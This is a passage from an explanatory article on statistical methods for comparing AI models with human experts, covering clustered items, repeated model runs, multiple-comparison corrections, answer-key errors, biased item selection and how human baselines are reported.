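1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, measure how well the model agrees with the remaining annotators, and how well the left-out annotator agrees with them.
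2. Calculate the share of items on which the model agrees at least as well as the left-out annotator, and the share on which the annotator agrees at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is higher than the annotator's share minus a margin, $\varepsilon$. The margin represents how much agreement researchers are willing to give up because a model is cheaper and faster. The paper suggests 0.2 when the annotators are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.
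4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the model agrees better than one annotator on 20% of 200 items, worse on 30% and equally well on 50%. The model then does at least as well as the annotator on 70% of the items, and the annotator does at least as well as the model on 80%. The model is 10 points behind, but it wins if the margin is 20 points, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.02 before the correction. The test is therefore a kind of non-inferiority test.

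This test suits tasks such as judging whether a comment is offensive, where human opinion is the only available standard. It is the wrong test for showing that a model is more accurate than experts, because it penalizes the model for being right when most of them are wrong. In the management study, most of the 32 pitches that only the ensemble got right would count against the ensemble. As with the other expert-by-expert methods, the result also applies only to the people who took part. A model passes if it wins against two of three annotators, but results from three people are not much evidence of how it would do against a fourth.

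## What if items are related, or the model's answers vary between runs?

McNemar's test and the paired bootstrap both assume that items are independent, so that knowing which side won one item doesn't help predict which will win another. This is often false, because a test may have several questions about one passage, several images from one patient, or several versions of one problem. Many language models can also answer the same question differently each time. Both situations make it easy to count the same evidence more than once.

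### Duplicated items

Suppose a model and an expert answer 100 items, and the discordant ones split 20 to 10 in the model's favor. The asymptotic version of McNemar's test gives

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(20-10)^2}{30} \approx 3.33, \qquad p \approx 0.068.$$

Now copy every item, along with both sides' answers. The test has 200 items, and the split is 40 to 20:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(40-20)^2}{60} \approx 6.67, \qquad p \approx 0.010.$$

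The gain is still 10 points and the copies add no new information, but the chi-squared statistic has doubled and the result has become significant. The bootstrap has the same problem. Its standard error falls from 5.4 to 3.8 points because it treats each copy as an independent draw.

Related items are usually less alike than this. If items come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the model-minus-expert differences on two items from the same group, the true variance of the gain is about

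$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

times what the usual formula gives. For exact duplicates, $m$ is 2 and $\rho$ is 1, so the factor is 2. A passage that is equally hard for both sides does little harm, since its difficulty cancels in the subtraction. The trouble comes from passages that suit one side better than the other.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* measured how much grouping increased the standard error of Anthropic's models' scores on three popular tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM asks each of its 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. The last column below converts the increase in standard error into the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

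| Test | Questions | Groups | Increase in standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | about 2,900 |

These figures are for a single model's score, so the effect on a paired gain could be smaller.

### Working with whole groups

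The simplest remedy is to resample groups instead of items. If 21 patients supplied the images, each bootstrap resample draws 21 patients with replacement and takes all their images, along with the model's and the experts' answers. The *MuSeToM* study resampled whole stories in the same way.

Clustered standard errors do the same job with a formula. Let $d_{ik}$ be the difference between the two sides' scores on item $i$ of group $k$, and $\bar d$ the overall gain. Then

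$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_k \Big(\sum_{i} (d_{ik} - \bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them, so deviations with the same sign accumulate and those with opposite signs cancel. If every group contains one item, the result is the ordinary bootstrap standard error.

*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of moderate grouping. Four language models each proposed a small experiment for each of 200 sets of research papers. An AI judge then compared every pair of proposals for the same set, six pairs per set and 1,200 in total. These pairs aren't independent, because each proposal appears in three of them and an excellent one can win all three. Resampling the 200 sets instead of the 1,200 pairs made the confidence intervals for the models' strengths 11% to 27% wider. The 1,200 pairs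 therefore gave about as much precision as 740 to 970 independent ones. The models differed enough in strength that their ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples under either method.

The judge also saw each pair in both orders, giving 2,400 verdicts. Wang and colleagues combined the two verdicts on each pair because treating them as independent would have doubled the apparent sample size, as in the duplicated test above.

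Comparing items in pairs can make it even harder to notice that a sample is small. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) checked whether AI reviewers make more comments on weak papers than on strong ones. Thirty papers of each kind can form 900 pairs, but the sample is still only 60 papers, so the researchers resampled papers rather than pairs.

### McNemar's test for grouped items

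Statisticians have adapted McNemar's test for related items in several ways. Michael Eliasziw and Allan Donner's 1991 version estimates the correlation within groups and divides the usual chi-squared statistic by a factor like the one above. It assumes that the correlation is the same in every group.

Nancy Obuchowski's version, from 1998, doesn't need that assumption. Write $b_k$ and $c_k$ for the discordant counts in group $k$, and $K$ for the number of groups. Her statistic then simplifies to

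$$\chi^2 = \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\left(\sum_k (b_k - c_k)\right)^2}{\sum_k (b_k - c_k)^2}.$$

The numerator is the same as in McNemar's test, but the denominator is the sum of the groups' squared net results rather than the number of discordant items. In the duplicated test, each of the 30 discordant pairs of copies has a net result of 2 or −2, so the denominator is 30 × 4 = 120. The ratio is 400/120, or 3.33, the same as before the items were copied.

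Valerie Durkalski and colleagues' version, from 2003, divides each group's net result by its number of items $n_k$:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_k (b_k - c_k)/n_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \left((b_k - c_k)/n_k\right)^2}.$$

This gives every group equal weight, so a patient with one image counts as much as a patient with ten, whereas Obuchowski's version gives every item equal weight. If the model's advantage depends on how many images a patient has, the two methods test different claims, and researchers should choose the one that uses the same weighting as the accuracy gain they report.

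*Adjustment to the McNemar's Test for the Analysis of Clustered Matched-Pair Data* (McCarthy, 2007) includes an example comparing PET and SPECT scans on 51 disease-free glands in 21 patients. SPECT alone was right on seven glands and PET alone on one, so SPECT's accuracy was 11.8 percentage points higher. But four of those seven glands came from just two patients.

| Method | Chi-squared | p-value |
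|---|---:|---:|
| McNemar, ignoring patients | 4.50 | 0.034 |
| Obuchowski | 2.88 | 0.090 |
| Durkalski | 2.32 | 0.128 |

The confidence interval for the gain changes in the same way. The simple interval runs from 1.4 to 22.1 points, while the one with the clustered standard error runs from −0.3 to 23.9.

The free R package *clust.bin.pair*, available on CRAN, includes all three tests, along with a later version by Zhao Yang and colleagues. Medical researchers already use these tests to evaluate AI. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used Obuchowski's method to test whether screening with AI was non-inferior to screening by human readers, with a 5-point margin. It grouped cases by the pair of readers who had arbitrated them, rather than by patient, so the method can also handle some of the dependence that arises when experts judge many items.

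### When there are few groups

All of these methods treat the group as the unit of evidence, so they work poorly when there are few groups, however many items each contains. With a single group, the deviations from the overall gain add up to zero, so the clustered standard error is zero, and a test with 1,000 questions about one long document would appear perfectly precise.

With a handful of groups, the clustered standard error is too small on average and very unreliable. Suppose the groups are equal in size and their average gains follow a normal distribution. An interval of 1.96 clustered standard errors on either side of the gain then contains the true value about 85% of the time with five groups and 93% with 20, instead of 95%. Multiplying the variance by $K/(K-1)$ and replacing 1.96 with a value from the $t$ distribution (2.78 for five groups, 2.09 for 20) restores 95% coverage in this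 ideal case. The correction is less reliable if one group is much larger than the rest.

For a p-value, it is safer to use a randomization test that swaps the two sides' scores for a whole group at once, because it doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation. In McCarthy's example, only six patients had a net result other than zero. Of the 64 ways to assign those six results to the two scans, 10 are at least as lopsided as the real one, so the p-value is 10/64, or 0.156, which is higher than in the other grouped tests. With only five groups, the p-value can't be lower than 2/32, or 0.0625, even if all five favor the model, just as five discordant items can't reach significance on the exact test.

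### Deciding what counts as a group

Whether items count as related depends on which new items the conclusion is about. Gong and colleagues drew the 120 management pitches from 19 journals, and every pitch from the same journal has the same correct tier. If the ensemble is good at recognizing the kind of work one journal publishes, it will tend to get that journal's pitches right together.

This doesn't matter for a conclusion about new articles from the same 19 journals, because the new pitches will come from those journals too. To claim that the ensemble would beat editors on pitches from other journals, researchers would have to treat the journals as a sample and resample them. With about five journals per tier, they would then have the problem of few groups.

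When items are nested, the best level to group by is usually the largest one over which researchers want to generalize. If a test has several images per patient and patients from several hospitals, grouping by patient supports a claim about new patients at those hospitals, but a claim about new hospitals requires grouping by hospital.

### One run, the most common answer or the average

Language models usually choose each word at random from a set of likely ones, so a second run can produce different answers. If researchers run the model several times on each item, they can score it in three ways:

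| Score on each item | What it describes | Can McNemar's test use it? |
|---|---|---|
| One run, right or wrong | One answer, including its luck | Yes |
| Most common answer, right or wrong | A system that asks several times and takes a vote | Yes |
| Share of runs that were right | How often a single answer is right | No |

Accuracy on a single run and accuracy averaged over several runs are the same on average, but the single run is noisier. The accuracy of the most common answer can be quite different. Suppose a model answers questions with two options, and is right in 70% of runs on 60 items and 30% of runs on the other 40. Its average accuracy is 54%, but with enough runs its most common answer is right on 60 of the 100 items. If the model were right in 45% of runs on the 60 items and 95% on the 40, its average accuracy would be 65%, but its most common answer would be right on only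 40 items.

In one study, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.3% in a single run but averaged 38.8% over eight. The ensemble's lead is therefore 17.5 points over the single run and 22.0 over the average. Gong and colleagues used the single run for McNemar's test because the test can't use an average. Their published chi-squared implies that only the ensemble was right on 40 pitches and only Gemini was right on 19.

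Chance alone could explain a difference of 4.5 points between one run and the average. If Gemini had the same 38.8% chance of being right on every pitch, its score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The variation would be smaller if some pitches were consistently easier for Gemini than others. Gemini scored above its average in the single run, which made the ensemble's advantage look smaller.

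However, the two sets of answers aren't fully comparable. The ensemble always picks the tier with the highest probability, which is roughly what a vote over many runs would do, while Gemini had only one random answer per pitch. Gemini's most common answer over the eight runs would have been a closer match, and McNemar's test could have used it. Readers may also be unsure what the 38.8% measures, because the methods section describes average accuracy and one part of the supplement describes the most common answer.

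A single run is still valid for McNemar's test, as long as the researchers don't choose it for its score. The best of eight runs will score about 1.4 standard deviations above the average, which could add as much as 6 points to Gemini's score on 120 pitches.

### What more runs can and can't do

Averaging several runs makes the estimated gain more precise, but only up to a point. If $K$ is now the number of runs per item, the variance of the gain is

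$$\frac{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_E^2 + \sigma_M^2/K}{n},$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is again the variation in the model's true advantage between items, and $\sigma_E^2$ and $\sigma_M^2$ are the noise in the experts' and the model's answers. More runs reduce only the last term.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an example for a single model's score, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across items. Two runs per item reduce the score's variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. In a comparison with experts, noise in the experts' answers makes the maximum reduction smaller.

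If a model answers with a single word and its developer reveals the probabilities of the possible answers, researchers can score each item by the probability of the right answer. This equals the model's average score on the item over unlimited runs, so they don't need to run the model repeatedly.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, makes answers vary less between runs but can also change the accuracy being measured. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* therefore advises against it unless researchers want to study the model at the lower temperature. At zero, the model always gives its most likely answer. If its chance of being right on true-or-false questions is spread evenly from one third to 1, its accuracy is 67% at the normal setting and 75% at zero.

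The most serious mistake is to pool the runs as if they were extra items. Eight runs on 120 pitches produce 960 answers, but still only cover 120 pitches. If the model gave the same answers every time, pooling would multiply the chi-squared by eight. Even if its answers varied a lot, pooling would compare all eight answers on a pitch with the same expert answer, so the experts' luck on that pitch would count eight times.

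The solution is to calculate one score per item before testing. For GPT-5.5, Gong and colleagues averaged the eight answers to each pitch and ran a paired t-test on the averages. Treating each item's runs as a group also works, and gives the same standard error if every item has the same number of runs. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five models on the same 100 orthodontic items, grouped responses by item when comparing different kinds of items.

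The best score depends on how people will use the model. If they will ask once and accept the answer, the average score over several runs is the most informative, and a paired bootstrap can give its confidence interval. If the product will take a vote across runs, researchers should test the vote, using the same number of runs as the product. When the budget allows only one run, McNemar's test on that run is fine.

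## When can a statistically significant gain still mislead?

A test can handle the items, the experts and the model's runs correctly and still give a misleading result. Researchers may have picked the model because it did well on these items, used an answer key that favors one side, or given the experts a harder task. The p-value doesn't account for these biases. Adding items reduces random error but not bias, so a biased gain becomes more significant.

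### Picking the winner

Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a model on 200 items that experts have also answered. Every version and the experts would score 80% in the long run, and their errors are unrelated. A version's score varies by about 2.8 points from one set of items to another, so the best of the 20 will score about 85.3% on average, a 5.3-point lead over the experts that is due only to luck.

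The chance that at least one of the 20 versions does significantly better than the experts is about 21%, compared with 2.5% for a single version. It is lower than the 40% expected from 20 independent comparisons because they all use the same expert answers.

Trying several prompts or tie-breaking rules and reporting the best result has the same effect. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have sometimes tested multiple variants of a model to overfit particular benchmarks, and could do the same with safety tests.

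One remedy is a stricter cut-off. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Sture Holm's 1979 correction is less severe and equally safe. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on. At the first failure it stops, and neither that comparison nor any later one is significant. These are the four comparisons that Gong and colleagues made with their ensemble:

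| Ensemble compared with | p-value | Holm's cut-off |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vote of 11 general-purpose models | 0.0010 | 0.0125 |
| Junior researchers' vote | 0.0020 | 0.0167 |
| Editors' vote | 0.0073 | 0.025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, single run | 0.0092 | 0.05 |

All four pass, as they do with the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0125. If the p-value for the editors had been 0.02, it would have passed Holm's correction but failed Bonferroni's.

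Holm's method limits the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. Suppose there is no true difference in $k$ of the comparisons. When the method first wrongly declares one of them significant, all $k$ are still on the list, so the cut-off is at most $0.05/k$. The chance that at least one of these $k$ p-values falls that low is at most 5%, whether or not the comparisons are related.

A correction can only account for the comparisons that researchers report, and it adjusts the p-value but not the gain. The winning version in the example would still appear 5.3 points better than it is.

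A confirmation set solves both problems. Researchers choose the model on one set of items, then compare it with the experts on a second set that they didn't use to choose it. On the second set, the lucky version's expected lead is zero. This needn't take any extra expert time, because experts only have to answer the second set. The confirmation set works only once, because if the model fails and the researchers try another version on the same items, they are selecting again.

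Selection can explain very little of the gain in the management study. The ensemble combines two of four fine-tuned models and was the best of the six possible pairs. But the pairs all got between 71 and 73 of the 120 pitches right, a range of 1.7 percentage points, and averaging three or all four models gave 72. If a weaker pair had missed two of the 32 pitches that only the ensemble got right, the split would have been 30 to 13, with an asymptotic p-value of about 0.0095. For one of the ensemble's two models, Gong and colleagues also used the version saved at the end of a fixed training schedule, so they could not have picked a version from earlier in training that happened to score well.

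### Wrong answers in the key

Random errors in the answer key shrink a gain, which is why they make non-inferiority easier to show. If a fraction $e$ of the key is wrong, each item has $K$ possible answers, and both sides' mistakes are spread evenly, the measured gain is

$$\left(1 - \frac{eK}{K-1}\right) \times \text{true gain}.$$

If 10% of the answer key is wrong, a true gain of 10 points shrinks to 8 points on yes-or-no items and 8.7 points on items with four options. The yes-or-no test would then need about 56% more items to detect the gain.

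Errors in the answer key can reverse a gain if they aren't random. Suppose a model and an expert answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and the key is wrong on eight of them because its writer held a common misconception. The expert holds it too and gives the wrong answer on seven of the eight, while the model gives the right answer on seven. On the other 92 questions, each gets 83 right. The model has answered 90 questions correctly and the expert 84, but when scored with the faulty key, the model gets 84 and the expert 90.

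Wrong labels are common enough to matter. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and had people check them. It estimates that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. Correcting or removing the wrong labels left the models' rankings unchanged, but such errors can still distort comparisons with experts, who may know the right answer where the key has the wrong one. With 3.3% of the labels wrong, an expert who made no mistakes would score 96.7%, and a model could score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

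Models can learn such errors if the same process labels both the training data and the test. In the management study, the labels in both sets came from the same assignment of journals to tiers. The strong tier has 30 pitches from only three journals, so if one of those journals belongs in a different tier, about ten pitches have the wrong label. The ensemble could have learned that mistake from its training examples, but the editors had no chance to.

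Researchers can check the answer key by asking specialists who took no part in the test to review it without seeing which answers came from the model and which from the experts. The specialists need to review only the items on which the model and the experts gave different answers. When both gave the same answer, correcting the key changes both scores equally, so the gain stays the same. Reviewing only the items the model apparently got wrong would be unfair, because corrections could raise the model's score but never lower it.

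### When the experts' votes are the key

Some tasks have no outside standard, so researchers use the experts' majority vote as the answer key. Comparing a model with those same experts then puts the model at a disadvantage, because each expert's own vote helped determine the key.

If the answer key is the majority vote of three experts who are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items, with independent errors, the key is right 89.6% of the time. An expert disagrees with the key only when the other two outvote them, which happens on 16% of items, so each expert scores 84%. A model that is also right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the experts' errors, scores only 73.8%. Even a model that is right 90% of the time scores 81.7%, so it appears worse than experts who make twice as many mistakes.

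Leave-one-out scoring removes this advantage. As in the alternative annotator test, researchers set aside each expert in turn and score both that expert and the model against the others. Here they use the others' majority vote as the answer key and average the results.

| Scored against | Each expert (80% right) | Model (80% right) | Model (90% right) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The truth | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
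| Vote of all three experts | 84.0% | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| Vote of the other two, where they agree | 76.5% | 76.5% | 85.3% |

The equally good model now ties with the experts, and the better one leads by 8.8 points instead of the full 10 because the key still contains some errors. With only three experts, the remaining two disagree on 32% of items, so the method works better with larger panels.

*HumanVQA* compares each participant with the majority of the others in this way. When participants read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked, their agreement with the rest averaged 0.63 on Cohen's kappa, which is like Fleiss' kappa but for two raters. The highest agreement between any model and any group of participants was about 0.4.

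Leave-one-out scoring, like the alternative annotator test, still penalizes a model for being right when most of the experts are wrong. Only evidence from outside the panel, such as a biopsy result, can correct this penalty.

### Predicting the journal or judging the idea

In the management study, the editors and the fine-tuned models had different tasks. The survey asked editors to rate the quality of each research idea, but the correct answer was the tier of the journal that published it. The models had been trained on 4,479 pitches labelled with those tiers. The editors had no such training, though they knew the journals well from their work.

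Gong and colleagues describe the journal tier as an institutional proxy for how a field evaluates ideas, not as a measure of true quality. They acknowledge that even a perfect judge of ideas would not match the answer key perfectly, because a good idea can end up in a lesser journal if the study was badly done, and a modest one can reach a top journal through excellent methods and writing.

They also argue that comparisons within a field remain valid because this noise affects every system equally. That is true of random noise, but journals may also favor certain topics or theories for reasons that have little to do with quality. A model trained on the journals' decisions can learn these preferences and score higher as a result, while an editor who sets them aside scores lower.

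A second experiment suggests that training taught the models a good deal about where the tier boundaries lie. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 did no better than chance at placing management pitches in the four tiers, but it picked the higher-tier pitch in 76.0% of 300 pairs. Fine-tuning raised that share to 84.3%. So the original model could already tell better-placed ideas from worse ones fairly well, but didn't know where the boundaries were. The editors may not have known either, since they roughly agreed on which ideas were better but not on the tiers. Only models took the paired test, so we can't tell how much of the ensemble's lead over the editors would remain on paired comparisons.

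Another result suggests the models may have relied partly on how the pitches were written. When Gong and colleagues replaced the full pitches with statements of 40 to 60 words, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, which is half of the ensemble, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The nano model may have lost cues in the wording, or it may have needed the theoretical detail that the short statements left out.

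A fairer test would ask the editors to predict the journal's tier, show them labelled examples and let them practice with feedback. To find out whether the model or the editors judge ideas better, researchers would need a different answer key, such as how the finished studies held up years later.

### Items chosen because someone failed them

Test developers often discard easy items, but whether an item is easy depends on who is answering it. Removing the items that one side gets right can create a large gap between the model and the experts.

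Suppose a new model and a group of experts each get 70% of 1,000 items right. The developers keep only the 400 items that an older model got wrong. The new model is similar to the old one, so it gets 40% of these right and 90% of the 600 the developers removed. The experts' mistakes are unrelated to the old model's, so they still score 70%. The experts and the new model tie on the full set, but the experts lead by 30 points on the published test, with a tiny p-value.

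The items in HellaSwag, a 2019 test by Rowan Zellers and colleagues, were built to defeat models. Each item asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage. The researchers generated wrong endings by computer and repeatedly selected those that fooled AI classifiers. People scored above 95% and the best models of the time below 48%. The gap is real on these items, but it doesn't measure how much worse the models were than people at completing ordinary passages.

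Filtering can also remove the items people find hard. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, suggest screening out items that are too difficult or frustrating, because participants may stop trying. This is sensible for collecting good data from people, but it raises the human score. If the experts in the example got only 20% right on the hardest 200 items, dropping those items would raise their score from 70% to 82.5%. A model that also scored 70%, but whose errors were unrelated to what people find hard, would stay at 70%.

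Even without filtering, the mix of items can determine whether models or humans score higher. In *HumanVQA*, each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong even under the best viewing conditions. For the 11 strongest models, three of the ten benchmarks supplied 76% of these questions, though those three benchmarks made up 30% of the test. Many of the questions involved small details in large images. A test with more such questions would favor the models.

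The best protection against biased item selection is to define a pool of items and draw from it at random before the model or the experts have answered any. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends including both tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI and tasks at the limits of human ability. Results should then be reported separately for each type of task, since the overall score depends on how many of each the developers included.

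### Time, tools and instructions

Changing the test conditions can shift a human baseline by more than the gain researchers want to measure. *HumanVQA* had people answer 960 questions about images under four conditions. They saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they wanted, and read the question either before or after the image. Accuracy rose from 66.9% in the hardest condition to 81.0% in the easiest, and by as much as 24 points on one benchmark. Of 20 models, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse of the image, but only 6 beat those who read the question first and had unlimited viewing time.

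The answer format can matter just as much. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, discuss a test on solving problems in virology experiments. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% when it had to choose one correct answer, but 44% on the harder version, which requires finding all the correct answers. The published expert scores come from the harder version, so comparing them with o3's 59% would credit the model with up to 15 points that came from an easier test.

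Time and motivation are harder to equalize, since a model doesn't get tired or bored. The management editors took a median of 923 seconds to finish the survey, or just under two minutes per pitch, including questions about their confidence and familiarity with the topic. They would presumably think longer about a real submission, and they would have the whole paper.

Cowley and colleagues recommend listing the abilities a task demands of people and removing demands that aren't part of the question. In their own experiment, people and an algorithm had to recognize a new type of object after seeing one example. They used computer-generated shapes so that people couldn't draw on past experience, and showed blurred reminders of earlier examples so that memory wouldn't limit people's performance.

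Identical conditions aren't always the right goal. If radiologists normally see a patient's earlier scans, withholding these from both sides fairly tests how well each reads a single image, but it provides little evidence about whether the model could replace radiologists. A test of replacement should give each side the information and tools it would have at work.

### What researchers should disclose

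Readers can rarely check any of this. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, recorded a human baseline in 146 cases and none in 305. The *HumanVQA* audit, which covered a collection of image benchmarks as it stood in January 2026, found a human baseline in 49 of 101 reports. Of those 49, 28 didn't say how many people took part, only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. For the audit, a language model located the relevant passages and an author verified every entry. Without these details about the human baselines, readers can't tell whether a study was done carefully.

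Cowley and colleagues want researchers to report how many people took part, how they were recruited, how much relevant experience they had and how much their results varied. They cite a claim of superhuman image classification that rested on a single human annotator. They also advise against using members of the research team as participants, who know too much about how the task is supposed to work.

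Under STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, developers should state how they created and checked the grading criteria, which version of the model they tested, and every important difference between the human and AI tests. For example, they should disclose whether experts answered only a random subset of the items or only those in their own specialty. They should also state what results would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance.

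Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out before the standard was published. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report complied fully or in part, but no report met any of the other seven. None gave an example question or specified what would have proved its conclusions wrong. The standard covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge, but most of its questions apply to any comparison with experts.

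Beyond what STREAM asks for, researchers reporting a paired comparison should publish each side's answer to every item, the number of models and prompts they tried, and the rule they used to select items. With the answers, readers can rescore both sides after correcting the key. Readers can't tell from the published results which models, prompts and items the researchers discarded.
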